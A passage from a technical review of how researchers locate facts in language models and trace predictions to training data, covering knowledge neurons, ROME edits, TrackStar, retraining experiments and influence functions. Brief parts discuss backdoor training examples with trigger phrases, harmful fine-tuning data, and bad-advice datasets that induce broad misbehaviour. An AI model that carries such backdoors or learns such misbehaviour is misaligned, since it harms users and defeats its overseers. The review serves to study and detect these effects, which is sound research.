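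In Llama 3 8B, three search methods agreed in classifying 77 per cent of facts as inconsistent. This percentage depends on a threshold that Chen and colleagues chose, but the scores themselves were low throughout. With the original search method, the average was 0.03 for the inconsistent facts and only 0.16 for the rest. (They also report a highly significant difference between the two groups, which is no surprise because they used the same score to separate them.)

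A low score could mean that the model uses different neurons for different wordings, or just that the search is noisy. The agreement between the three methods does not settle this, because all of them are versions of integrated gradients and may make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues therefore tried to erase the inconsistent facts by setting the weights of the located neurons to zero. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with success rates from 0 to 1:

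| Neurons removed | Erased for the original wording | Erased for other wordings | Unrelated answers preserved | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those found for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those found for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Those with consistently high scores | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

The neurons found for one wording affect the answer to that wording, so the search results are not pure noise, but those neurons have almost no effect on the answer when the question is reworded. Removing the neurons found for every wording erases the fact more widely, but doubles the model's perplexity and damages half of the unrelated answers.

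Chen and colleagues conclude that for such facts, the neurons are specific to the query, not the fact. But even these "inconsistent" facts seem to have some neurons that work across several wordings. The last row of the table shows results for their improved method, which ranks neurons by their average score across wordings, minus a penalty for variation. Removing the neurons it found erased the fact under other wordings seven times as often as removing the neurons found with one wording, with little extra damage. The last step of the original search was a cruder way to look for such shared neurons.

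They also found that suppressing the strongest attention scores made the knowledge neurons less active and the right answer less likely, but hardly affected other neurons. They take this to mean that attention selects the neurons that store the answer. It could also mean that attention delivers the fact from elsewhere in the model and the neurons only pass it on. Distinguishing these possibilities would require testing what information reaches the neurons.

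### What a successful edit proves

People often cite the editing method ROME as evidence that researchers can locate facts. ROME rewrites a feed-forward matrix in a middle layer, which its developers chose by causal tracing. Causal tracing adds random noise to the subject of the prompt so that the model answers wrongly, then restores one internal state at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer.

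In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues compared causal tracing results with the success of edits and found essentially no relationship between the two. A successful edit to a layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer stores the fact. Causal tracing restores each state and measures the actual effect without using gradients, so this finding is not direct evidence about gradients, although it is sometimes used against localisation in general.

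ROME's edits can also be superficial. Niu and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL give Rome as the capital of Canada, but the edited model still wrote that "Ottawa is the capital of Canada". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. On their test sets, ROME changed the targeted answer in at least 96 per cent of cases, but the edits carried over to reversed statements and synonyms much less often. Reversal is a demanding test, because the original model may have learned "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately. The toothache result is harder to explain this way, because "toothache" and "tooth pain" mean the same thing.

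The same weakness appears in questions that take several steps. Zhao and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits for such questions. In their tests, GPT-2 XL recalled 61.5 per cent of the facts inserted with ROME but answered only 12.5 per cent of the questions that required combining a new fact with others.

The same study has some of the best evidence in favour of gradient-based localisation. Zhao and colleagues taught GPT-2 Large new facts by training only the parts of the model in the circuits they had found. They then repeated the training on other parts, using 1,000 cases:

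| Parts trained | Direct questions right (%) | Multi-step questions right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | 73.17 | 67.73 |
| The whole model | 61.40 | 39.30 |
| All feed-forward layers | 58.85 | 26.00 |
| The same number of random connections | 26.35 | 15.13 |

The choice of location mattered here, because training a circuit chosen by gradients worked far better than training a random one of the same size. It also worked better than training the whole model, but that result is harder to interpret because the whole model includes the circuit. Training fewer parts may have prevented unwanted changes elsewhere, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, or the training settings may have suited smaller updates.

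The circuits probably don't each store a single fact. Zhao and colleagues compared the circuits for 200 different cases and found much more overlap than chance would produce, as one would expect if the circuits include general machinery for answering this kind of question. When they kept only 100 to 300 connections, the model still got about 62 per cent of direct questions right, but its accuracy on four-step questions fell to about 25 per cent. Recalling an edited fact evidently takes fewer connections than reasoning with it.

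### Planting a sentence in known neurons

Editing experiments test the editing method as well as the location. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, separate the two by teaching a model new information in neurons they chose. For each of 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, they trained only the value vectors of a random 1 per cent of the model's feed-forward neurons until the model had memorised the sentence. A localisation method then has to find those neurons.

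They compared five methods. Integrated gradients is the score behind knowledge neurons. Zero-Out removes one neuron at a time and measures the exact change in loss. Activations ranks the neurons by the size of what they add to the layer's output. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, learn a mask. Slimming multiplies the activity of each neuron $i$ by an adjustable number $m_i$ and, with the model's own parameters frozen, trains these numbers to minimise

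$$L(m) + \lambda \sum_i |m_i|$$

The first term is the loss on the sentence. The second is a penalty that pushes every $m_i$ towards zero, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The neurons that keep a high $m_i$ are the ones the model needs to reproduce the sentence. Hard Concrete is similar but pushes each $m_i$ close to 0 or 1, so that training resembles actually removing neurons.

The table gives the percentage of the chosen neurons that each method ranked in its top 1 per cent:

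| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5 | 29.7 | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| Slimming | 48.1 | 19.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |
| Zero-Out | 24.9 | 4.1 | 10.6 | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 4.3 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Activations | 3.0 | 2.1 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Random | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Integrated gradients does far better than chance but finds less than half as many of the neurons that hold the sentence as Hard Concrete does. Its scores are close to those of Zero-Out, which measures the exact effect of removing each neuron. This suggests that the inaccuracy of gradients is not the main problem here, because even exact measurements of removing one neuron at a time would miss most of these neurons.

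The likely reason is redundancy, since each sentence is spread over many neurons (about 370 in the smallest model). A learned mask changes all the neurons together, so it can detect that the model needs a group of them even if it can do without any single one. If two neurons supply the same answer, the penalty favours keeping only one. The mask then shows that the model needs one of the pair, but which one it keeps may be arbitrary.

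When Chang, Thomason and Jia put each sentence into only 0.1 per cent of the neurons, integrated gradients nearly matched Hard Concrete in the smallest model, finding 53.5 per cent of the chosen neurons against 56.4 per cent. In GPT-2 XL, the gap remained large (13.8 per cent against 47.5). In both Pythia models, ranking the neurons by Activations found more of the chosen neurons than integrated gradients did.

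The benchmark is imperfect. Only the chosen neurons changed, but the model may also need unchanged neurons to produce the sentence. A method that ranks those highly would be wrong by the benchmark's standard, even though those neurons matter. A sentence planted in random neurons may also be harder to find than one learned in ordinary training.

### Deleting a memorised passage

The second benchmark of Chang, Thomason and Jia addresses that last problem by using passages that the models memorised in pretraining, 505 for each Pythia model and 105 for GPT-2 XL. Nobody knows which neurons hold these passages, so the benchmark uses the erasure test. It removes the neurons that a method has chosen and measures how much of the target passage and of the other memorised passages the model can still reproduce. It allows only removal because a more flexible edit could succeed even in the wrong place.

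Removing the 0.5 per cent of neurons that Hard Concrete selected in Pythia 6.9B made the model forget 57.7 per cent of the target passage on average. The effect was substantial, but it required removing around 2,500 neurons, compared with about four per fact in BERT. The neurons therefore pass the first half of the erasure test fairly well, but they fail the second because the neurons selected by every method also affected other memorised passages.

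Chang, Thomason and Jia report that the two benchmarks rank the methods in the same order, with integrated gradients below both learned masks. The Activations results for Pythia show, however, that the order on the first benchmark depends somewhat on the settings. Chang and colleagues are more optimistic than the critics of knowledge neurons and call all five methods promising. The results support this view for narrowing a search to neurons that matter, but not for finding neurons that hold only one passage.

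### From gradient scores to learned removal

Research on parameter decomposition has also moved from gradient scores to learned removal. Parameter decomposition splits a model's parameters into a sum of components, chosen so that the model needs only a few for any one input. It does not assume that neurons or layers are the natural units of storage. The first version, *Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), used gradients to estimate which components an input needed. Its successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), trains a function to predict how far each component can be removed, and tests those predictions by removing components in random amounts.

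The developers complained mainly that the first version took too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings. The revised version also replaces a first-order estimate of the effect of removal with actual removals during training. Both papers rely mainly on small models whose correct components are known in advance, so they are not evidence about where a large language model stores a fact.

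Learned removal also has problems on larger models. *MIB* (2025) compares methods for finding circuits in models that include Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. UGS, which learns a mask over the connections, did not fit in the memory of an 80-gigabyte graphics processor for the larger models. Testing every connection exactly was too slow. EAP-IG, which needs less computation, had a clearer lead over both UGS and plain edge attribution patching on one of the benchmark's two measures. The tasks, which included arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, test whether a circuit reproduces a behaviour. That is easier to establish than whether the circuit stores a particular fact.

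A location can also go out of date when a model is trained further. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns against relying on a fixed map of the model during post-training, the stage after pretraining. It reports that an approach designed to anticipate later changes gave better and more stable results than fixed maps. One of the fixed methods it compared was DEPN, which finds neurons that may hold private information by using the same kind of score that Dai and colleagues used for facts.

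## Influencing a prediction and stating a fact

Most retrieval benchmarks count a training document as correct only if it states the fact in the query. But a model can learn to predict that Maria Skłodowska (later Marie Curie) was born in Warsaw from documents that don't mention her birthplace. If it is trained on documents about many people with Polish names who were born in Warsaw, it may start to predict that city for anyone whose name looks Polish. A gradient method that ranks those documents first has found what influenced the prediction, but the benchmark counts them all as errors. On this argument, a gradient method can score lower than BM25 without being wrong about influence.

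The argument could excuse almost any bad result, because one can always claim that an irrelevant document had a hidden influence. To check such a claim, we have to measure how the documents affect the model.

### One more training step

Chang and colleagues, who developed TrackStar, measured both influence on a prediction and whether the text states the fact, using the same rankings. They trained a model with eight billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages. For each of 5,415 facts, they ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, of which only 2.5 on average state the fact. Because they ranked every sentence, these scores are not upper bounds like those from 2022.

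To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved sentence and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. They did this for each of the top ten sentences and averaged the changes.

| Method | MRR | Facts with a correct sentence in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 77.3% | +0.41 |
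| Gecko (compares text embeddings) | 0.620 | 79.4% | +0.31 |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.1% | −0.02 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.064 | 11.4% | +0.35 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.266 | 35.8% | +0.65 |
| Cosine with curvature correction | 0.290 | 39.9% | +0.85 |
| Cosine with optimiser's rescaling | 0.300 | 41.3% | +0.71 |
| Cosine with both | 0.295 | 40.6% | +0.87 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 49.6% | +0.90 |
| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | – | – | +0.52 |

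Chang and colleagues match several of these rows to earlier methods. The plain dot product is close to TracIn with one checkpoint, and the cosine with the optimiser's rescaling is close to the 2022 method and to LESS.

BM25 is much better than TrackStar at finding sentences that state the fact, but TrackStar's sentences raise the answer's probability more than twice as much. The last row is the most informative because it leaves out BM25. Sentences labelled as stating the fact raise the answer's probability by 0.52 points on average, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's choices. Even if TrackStar's top ten included all 2.5 labelled sentences, with average effects, the other 7.5 would have to raise the probability by an average of about 1.03 points each. Some of those may also state the fact, since the labelling was automatic, but that would not explain why their effect is about twice that of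 the labelled sentences.

This defence doesn't apply to the plain dot product, because the sentences it retrieved had less influence than BM25's. Unit normalisation alone raised its MRR from 0.064 to 0.266 and its influence from 0.35 to 0.65. The gain in influence is surprising, because a dot product should predict the effect of a training step better than a cosine does. Chang and colleagues conclude that normalisation removes noise. Gradient clipping could also contribute, if their training run used it. The extra training step uses one sentence, so clipping would limit each sentence's step separately, and a cosine would then be closer to the right prediction.

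TrackStar's last component, a matrix that suppresses what all the queries have in common, raised MRR from 0.295 to 0.365 but influence only from 0.87 to 0.90. It mainly helps TrackStar find text that states the fact.

TRAK's failure on the full collection shows how much the size of the search matters. With about 300 distractors per query, as in earlier tests, Chang and colleagues got an MRR of 0.401 from it. They attribute the failure mostly to the lack of normalisation and to TRAK's log-odds correction, which it applies to a whole passage instead of to each token. The factor $1-p$ made little difference. Averaged over a candidate's tokens, it was between 0.6 and 1.0, whereas in CATT it was below 0.01 for the documents that stated the facts.

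### What the extra step leaves out

The extra training step favours gradient methods, much as labels based on wording favour BM25. A gradient score estimates the effect of a small training step from the final parameters, and the test takes such a step. TrackStar's success shows that the estimate is fairly good, but it doesn't show that the model learned its facts from these sentences.

By the end of training, the model answered about 71 per cent of the queries correctly. Training on a sentence that states a fact the model already knows can have little effect, even if similar sentences were essential earlier. The ranked Wikipedia sentences were also not the model's training set, so their scores describe how training on them could affect the model.

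A second experiment ranked the C4 passages that the model had trained on. A separate language model judged whether each passage stated the fact, with an error rate of 11 to 13 per cent in a manual check.

| Method | MRR | Change in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | +0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.636 | +0.54 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | +0.04 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | +1.95 |
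| TrackStar | 0.338 | +2.11 |

Both the dot product and the cosine include the optimiser's rescaling here. The pattern is the same, but the gap in influence is wider. For facts that C4 mentions between 100 and 1,000 times, close to 40 per cent of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and about another 40 per cent matched at least part of one entity's name.

Some of these partial matches are plausible influences. For the native language of the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the method returned a passage saying that he was born in Amsterdam, from which a model could guess "Dutch". For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California, but a model might well associate the first name with Ethiopia. For the city where Cadillac was founded, however, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics,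 and nobody has a good explanation for how that would influence the answer.

A plausible story about a single passage is weak evidence because the measured effects are averages. These effects also don't show whether a passage affects the query specifically. A text that repeats "English" dozens of times may raise the probability of "English" for every question about a language, including those where it is wrong. To rule this out, we would have to measure the same step's effect on other questions.

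TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and the amount of training. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that more capable models rely more on passages that state a fact. That would help with tracing larger models, but another possible explanation is that better models have less noisy gradients.

### Removing sentences and retraining

Retraining without a document tests whether the model needed it. The developers of TRAK fine-tuned mT5-small again without the training examples that their method ranked highest, and found that the labelled sentences mattered less than those chosen with gradients. Chang and colleagues point out that their own result echoes this one. In later retraining by Yu and colleagues, removing the top choices of TRAK's log-odds version also did far more damage than removing the same number of labelled sentences.

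This is the best evidence that gradient methods find training examples that influence a prediction without stating the fact. Part of the effect was general, since accuracy also fell on other facts with the same relation. mT5's training before fine-tuning had also included Wikipedia, which may be why it didn't need the labelled sentences.

Sindlinger and colleagues avoided that problem by training small GPT-2-type models from scratch on two corpora, Wikipedia (4.8 billion tokens) and a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text (5.6 billion tokens). For each fact a model had learned, they deleted every sentence naming both of its entities. They also deleted sentences naming only one of the two if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions. Then they trained a new model on the remaining text.

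After the deletions, accuracy on facts that the corpus supported fell surprisingly little, from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent for Wikipedia and from 18.8 to 15.1 per cent for the other corpus. The original Wikipedia model answered correctly on about 660 of 3,221 facts. The retrained model got 261 of these wrong but still got about 400 right, although the filter had removed the sentences that link the two entities. The filter may have missed some unusual names, and the questions were multiple-choice, so a model could sometimes guess from related facts. Even so, the results support the idea that a model can give the right answer without training on text that states it.

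The net fall of 3.2 points implies that the retrained model also correctly answered about 158 questions that the original had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to the loss of competing answers. With "Warsaw" gone from the corpus, for instance, "Prague" could become the model's top answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. But they trained each model only once, and two training runs will differ on some facts by chance. If chance produced many of the gains, it probably produced many of the losses too, so some of the 261 facts may not have depended on the deleted sentences.

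They then tested whether gradient methods could find the deleted sentences for the lost facts. To focus on the fact, they subtracted each sentence's influence on a false version ("Paris is in Germany") from its influence on the true one ("Paris is in France"). At most 35 per cent of the top ten sentences named both entities in the openly licensed corpus, and at most 26 per cent did in Wikipedia. These rates are far above chance in a ranking with five million other sentences, but most of the top results still did not name both entities. BM25 did worse than the best gradient method on this test, mainly because the subtraction left it with little more than the words "France" and "Germany". It improved substantially when it ranked sentences by the true version alone.

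About two-thirds of the texts in K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model named only one of the two entities, and 22 per cent of the top ten had no finite verb (for example, "Buenos Aires, October 23."). Sindlinger and colleagues believe these very short texts rank highly because of unit normalisation. If so, this looks like superficial matching, though a name on its own can still make the model a little more likely to produce that name.

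The retraining can't show whether the one-entity sentences mattered. For rarer entities, the filter deleted them along with the sentences that named both entities, and for common entities it left them in. Deleting only the one-entity sentences that a gradient method ranks highly would test this directly.

The same study has a clearer result for grammar, where BM25 was better than the gradient methods at finding the sentences the model needed. At the larger corpus sizes, deleting sentences with reflexive pronouns left the model no better than chance at choosing "The boy hurt himself" over "The boy hurt herself", so it evidently needed those sentences. They made up all of BM25's top ten, but at most 30 per cent of the gradient methods' top ten. K-FAC's top ten also included sentences with related constructions, such as "The boy hurt his knee". These may have helped, but they were not enough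 on their own, because the model failed even with them in the corpus.

### When the gradient follows the format

The strongest support for the view that gradients match superficial features comes from an experiment by Kim and colleagues. Gradients aligned at about 0.4 across tasks with the same type of answer format, but at about 0 for the same task in different types of format. The pattern held in eight models from four families and from early pretraining onwards. The gradients excluded the embedding tables, so the match could not come from the embeddings of shared answer words.

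These figures are easy to misread, because they are not cosines between individual examples. Kim and colleagues took the average cosine between examples of two datasets, $\hat{c}(A,B)$, and corrected it for how much the examples vary within each dataset:

$$\tilde{c}(A,B) = \frac{\hat{c}(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\, c_B}}$$

Here $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the average cosines within each dataset. If examples have an average cosine of 0.02 across the two datasets and 0.05 within each, the corrected value is 0.4. It describes the direction a whole dataset has in common, even though two examples from it may hardly be alike.

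A particular fact, however, is stated in individual examples. Suppose a gradient has one entry for the format and one for the fact, and the query's gradient is (1, 0.5). An example in the same format about a different fact has the gradient (1, 0) and scores 1. A plain sentence that states the fact has the gradient (0, 0.5) and scores 0.25, so it ranks below the example that only matches the format. But if all the candidates are plain sentences, their first entries are all 0, and the order depends only on the fact.

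The result is therefore most worrying when a collection mixes formats, as fine-tuning sets do. Kim and colleagues studied only fine-tuning examples, with the loss computed only on the answer, so their finding may not apply to ordinary pretraining text. Something similar does seem to happen in pretraining, though, since Chang and colleagues had to suppress passages that imitated the template of their queries.

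A training example's influence can be real even when it comes from a match in format. A model that learns to answer one question with a single letter becomes more likely to answer the next with a letter, which makes the correct letter more likely too. Someone who wants to know where the model learned about Curie would rightly call that influence superficial, but a training step on the example would still raise the answer's probability.

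### How far the methods agree

The distinction matters in practice because BM25 and influence functions can favour largely different documents. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, used both to rank 100,000 documents for 100 varied prompts and the models' responses. For OLMo2-1B, a small open model, the two methods' top 100 lists shared 11 per cent of their documents, well above the 0.1 per cent expected from unrelated rankings.

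The overlap was 11 per cent with EK-FAC and 1 per cent with plain gradients. Anders and colleagues infer that better estimates of influence agree more with BM25. This counts against the idea that plain gradients disagree with BM25 because they detect subtle influences, since EK-FAC has a better theoretical basis and agrees with BM25 more. However, they had no retraining results to confirm which estimate was more accurate. They also ranked documents by the absolute size of the influence, so a document that made the response less likely could come first.

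They suggest saving time by using BM25 to choose candidates and an influence function to reorder them. But in their results, only 28 per cent of the 100 most influential documents were among BM25's top 1,000, so a filter of that size would discard the rest before the influence function could score them.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on 35 fine-tuned models, using 1,000 training documents for each. They tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Methods of the same family, such as two gradient methods, often predicted each other with more than 75 per cent accuracy. Between families, only word overlap and text embeddings predicted each other with more than 65 per cent accuracy. So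 gradient methods order documents differently from text-based ones.

Schoenegger and Roth also found pairs of methods that predicted each other well although their full rankings barely correlated. A likely explanation is that their predictor can learn to reverse the order for individual queries. If one method ranks three documents A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, the predictor can get every pair of documents right although the methods agree on none. If two methods agree on some queries and reverse each other on others, their average correlation can be close to zero. Schoenegger and Roth instead conclude that methods can agree on which of two documents matters more without agreeing on the whole ranking. This seems less likely because a ranking consists of such pairs, and Kendall's correlation, one of the measures they used, counts how many pairs two rankings put in the same order.

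Disagreement of this kind shows that the methods are not interchangeable, but it can't show which of them is right about the model.

### A test that separates influence from superficial matching

The most direct test of a gradient method is to remove the documents it selects and retrain the model, but this needs two comparisons. One compares the result with retraining after removing other documents of similar wording, length and format. If that harms the model's answer as much, the method has only found a type of document. The other compares the harm to that answer with the harm to the model's answers to different questions of the same kind. If those suffer equally, the documents taught the model something general, such as how to name a city when asked for a birthplace.

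The retraining by Yu and colleagues comes closest. The comparison with BM25's choices accounts for shared words, and the comparison with other facts that have the same relation shows how specific the damage was. By both measures, the gradient methods with log-odds scores had found some influence specific to the queried facts. But the experiment used a small fine-tuned model and 50 facts, and it had no comparison for format or length. For large models, *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) points out that even approximate versions of removing one example at a time take hundreds of retrainings.

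They built a test that takes less compute and in which the cause of an answer is known. They took questions whose answers were one of about 20 entities, and in half of the training examples for each entity they replaced the answer with a wrong one, such as "Google" for "Microsoft". A model trained on this data sometimes makes the same replacement in questions it has not seen, and the method has to find the altered training examples that explain the wrong answer. Because the model has not seen these questions, the altered examples apparently don't state the answer being traced, so a method scores well by finding indirect influence.

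The training did cause the errors. Llama 3.1 8B gave the planted wrong answer to 43.6 per cent of the held-out questions, against 1.9 per cent in what seems to be a comparison without the relevant examples. The table shows recall at 50 and MRR for three models:

| Method | Recall, Pythia-1B | Recall, Llama 3.2 1B | Recall, Llama 3.1 8B | MRR, Pythia-1B | MRR, Llama 3.2 1B | MRR, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
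| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 | 0.771 | 0.683 | 0.826 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 | 0.790 | 0.758 | 0.965 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 | 0.768 | 0.786 | 0.303 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.970 |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 | 0.772 | 0.807 | 0.991 |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.485 | not run | 0.766 | 0.881 | not run |

BM25 now does worse than the gradient cosine in every model and on both measures, which confirms that its lead on other benchmarks comes partly from wording that queries share with the correct documents. Jiao and colleagues' table doesn't support their claim that attribution methods consistently beat the simpler ones. On the largest model, the dot product does much worse than BM25, and comparing the model's hidden states, which requires no gradients, does as well as the gradient cosine. The test gives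 good reason to use the model instead of only the text, but less reason to prefer gradients.

Jiao and colleagues also tested methods on examples that look alike but teach opposite behaviour. The task was to find fewer than 100 harmful answers among 10,000 harmless ones. In a harder version, they added answers refusing similar harmful requests. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, LESS fell from 0.627 to 0.372 for Llama 3.1 8B, because gradient methods often picked out the refusals. Wildguard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. The refusals may have strongly influenced how the model handles such requests, but they would have pushed it away from harmful answers, so their influence doesn't justify picking them out.

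The method that best detects harmful examples does not necessarily find the most influential ones. In the version without added refusals, Wildguard detected harmful examples better than LESS in most cases. But when Jiao and colleagues removed each method's top 30 examples and retrained, the models gave fewer seriously harmful answers with LESS's choices removed than with Wildguard's, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The differences were often small, and removing Wildguard's choices raised one model's rate of harmful answers from 74 to 80 per cent, which suggests a lot of noise between training runs.

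Deleting an example may also be a weak way to reveal its influence. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewriting the responses in examples chosen by influence affected a model much more than deleting the examples or giving them more weight. A method may therefore have chosen well even if deletion causes only a small drop, although a rewritten example also teaches the model something new.

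Retraining can confirm that examples are influential even when researchers can't tell from the text why they are. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) applied influence functions to datasets of bad advice. Fine-tuning on such datasets can make a model behave badly in general. As predicted, training on examples with high influence scores produced more of this behaviour, and training on those with low scores produced less. The researchers also rated how wrong and how assertive the advice was. These ratings correlated somewhat with influence, but selecting examples by them worked less well than selecting by influence, and the researchers found no convincing account of what the influential examples had in common.

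## One checkpoint and the whole training run

Most of the scores described so far use gradients from the end of training or from a few checkpoints. When these scores fail, gradients may be the wrong tool for tracing examples, or the researcher may be computing them at the wrong point in training. Methods that differentiate through every step of a training run help decide between these explanations. They use only derivatives, yet in some experiments they predict the outcome of retraining almost perfectly.

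### What the influence function assumes

Let $J$ be the average training loss and $\theta^*$ the parameters that minimise it. If an example $z$ gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$, the minimum moves to new parameters $\theta_\epsilon$, where the gradient of the reweighted loss is zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(\theta_\epsilon, z) = 0$$

To first order around $\theta^*$, this becomes

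$$\nabla J(\theta^*) + H(\theta_\epsilon - \theta^*) + \epsilon \nabla L(\theta^*, z) \approx 0$$

Dropping the first term and solving for the shift gives $-\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(\theta^*, z)$, the core of the influence function. The derivation relies on four assumptions:

- Training has converged, so $\nabla J(\theta^*)$ is zero.
- The minimum is unique. Otherwise, retraining from scratch could end somewhere else entirely.
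- The Hessian $H$ has an inverse, which at a minimum means that the loss curves upwards in every direction.
- The reweighting is small enough for a first-order approximation.

The first three assumptions usually don't hold for language models. Engineers stop training before it converges, many different parameter settings fit the data equally well, and the loss is flat or curves downwards in some directions. The fourth is reasonable for one document among millions, but not for all the documents that state a fact.

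A toy model with two parameters shows why uniqueness matters. Its two training examples have losses $\frac{1}{2}(a-4)^2$ and $\frac{1}{2}(b-3)^2$, and training moves the parameters from (0, 0) to (4, 3). Retraining from scratch without the second example gives (4, 0). But continuing from (4, 3) without it changes nothing, because the model already fits the remaining example. The influence function also predicts no change, since the second example's gradient is zero at (4, 3). Similarly, a language model might never have learned Curie's birthplace without a certain sentence, even though nothing in the rest of the data would make the trained model forget it.

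### Wrong answers or a different question

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of retraining. They started with an iris flower classifier small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 when they trained the network with weight decay and 0.508 without. This fits the theory, because weight decay adds upward curvature in every direction. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

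The rank correlation was lower for larger networks. For the handwritten digit that each network predicted worst, it was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters but 0.22 for ResNet-50, which has 50 layers. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining itself was unreliable there. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes over all the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of leaving out one photograph.

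Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divide the mismatch with retraining into five parts:

| Part | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from the initial parameters, while the estimate starts from the trained ones |
| Proximity gap | Damping keeps the estimate close to the trained parameters |
| Non-convergence gap | If training stopped early, retraining also shows the effect of training for longer |
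| Linearisation error | The estimate is a first-order approximation |
| Solver error | Software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian |

In every neural network they tested, the three gaps were larger than the two errors. In a small transformer trained on text, the non-convergence gap was the largest. That gap might explain the poor results Basu and colleagues got. The warm-start gap can't, because Basu and colleagues had continued training from the final parameters.

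Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions with damping give good answers to a different question. They call its exact answer the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the trained parameters $\theta^s$ and finds the $\theta$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) - \epsilon L(\theta, z) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the weight removed from $z$, normally $1/N$. The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. With cross-entropy, $D_i$ measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The middle term rewards a higher loss on $z$, and the last keeps the parameters close to their trained values. When $\epsilon$ is zero, the trained parameters are the exact minimum, even if training stopped early.

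To compare the three targets, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, from networks that classify handwritten digits. These are the rank correlations with the influence estimates:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
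| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Twenty examples are too few for precise correlations, but the difference between the first and last columns is large in every row. This result is a good defence of the calculation, but it is less helpful for finding which sentence taught the model a fact, because the PBRF describes how a finished model would change if we pushed it away from an example. In the toy model, the PBRF is also zero for the example that taught the model its value of $b$. Bae and colleagues make a more convincing case that the PBRF can serve other uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled data.

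### Tests on seven-billion-parameter models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, two models with seven billion parameters, using LoRA. They then checked whether each method's top choice for a test example was a training example of the same kind. The kinds were harmful answers, categories of emotion, grammar or arithmetic, and "backdoor" examples, in which a trigger phrase makes the model misbehave. For comparison, they also ranked examples by the similarity of the model's hidden states. The table gives the accuracy for Llama 2 in per cent:

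| Task | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, 50% of the data | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful answers, 8% of the data | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotion, five categories | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Grammar, ten categories | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic, ten categories | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Backdoors, five triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

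LiSSA and DataInf are influence functions with different approximations of the inverse Hessian. An accuracy of 0.1 per cent is far below the 8 per cent expected from picking examples at random. One possible cause is that a few harmless examples have very large gradients and rank first for almost every query.

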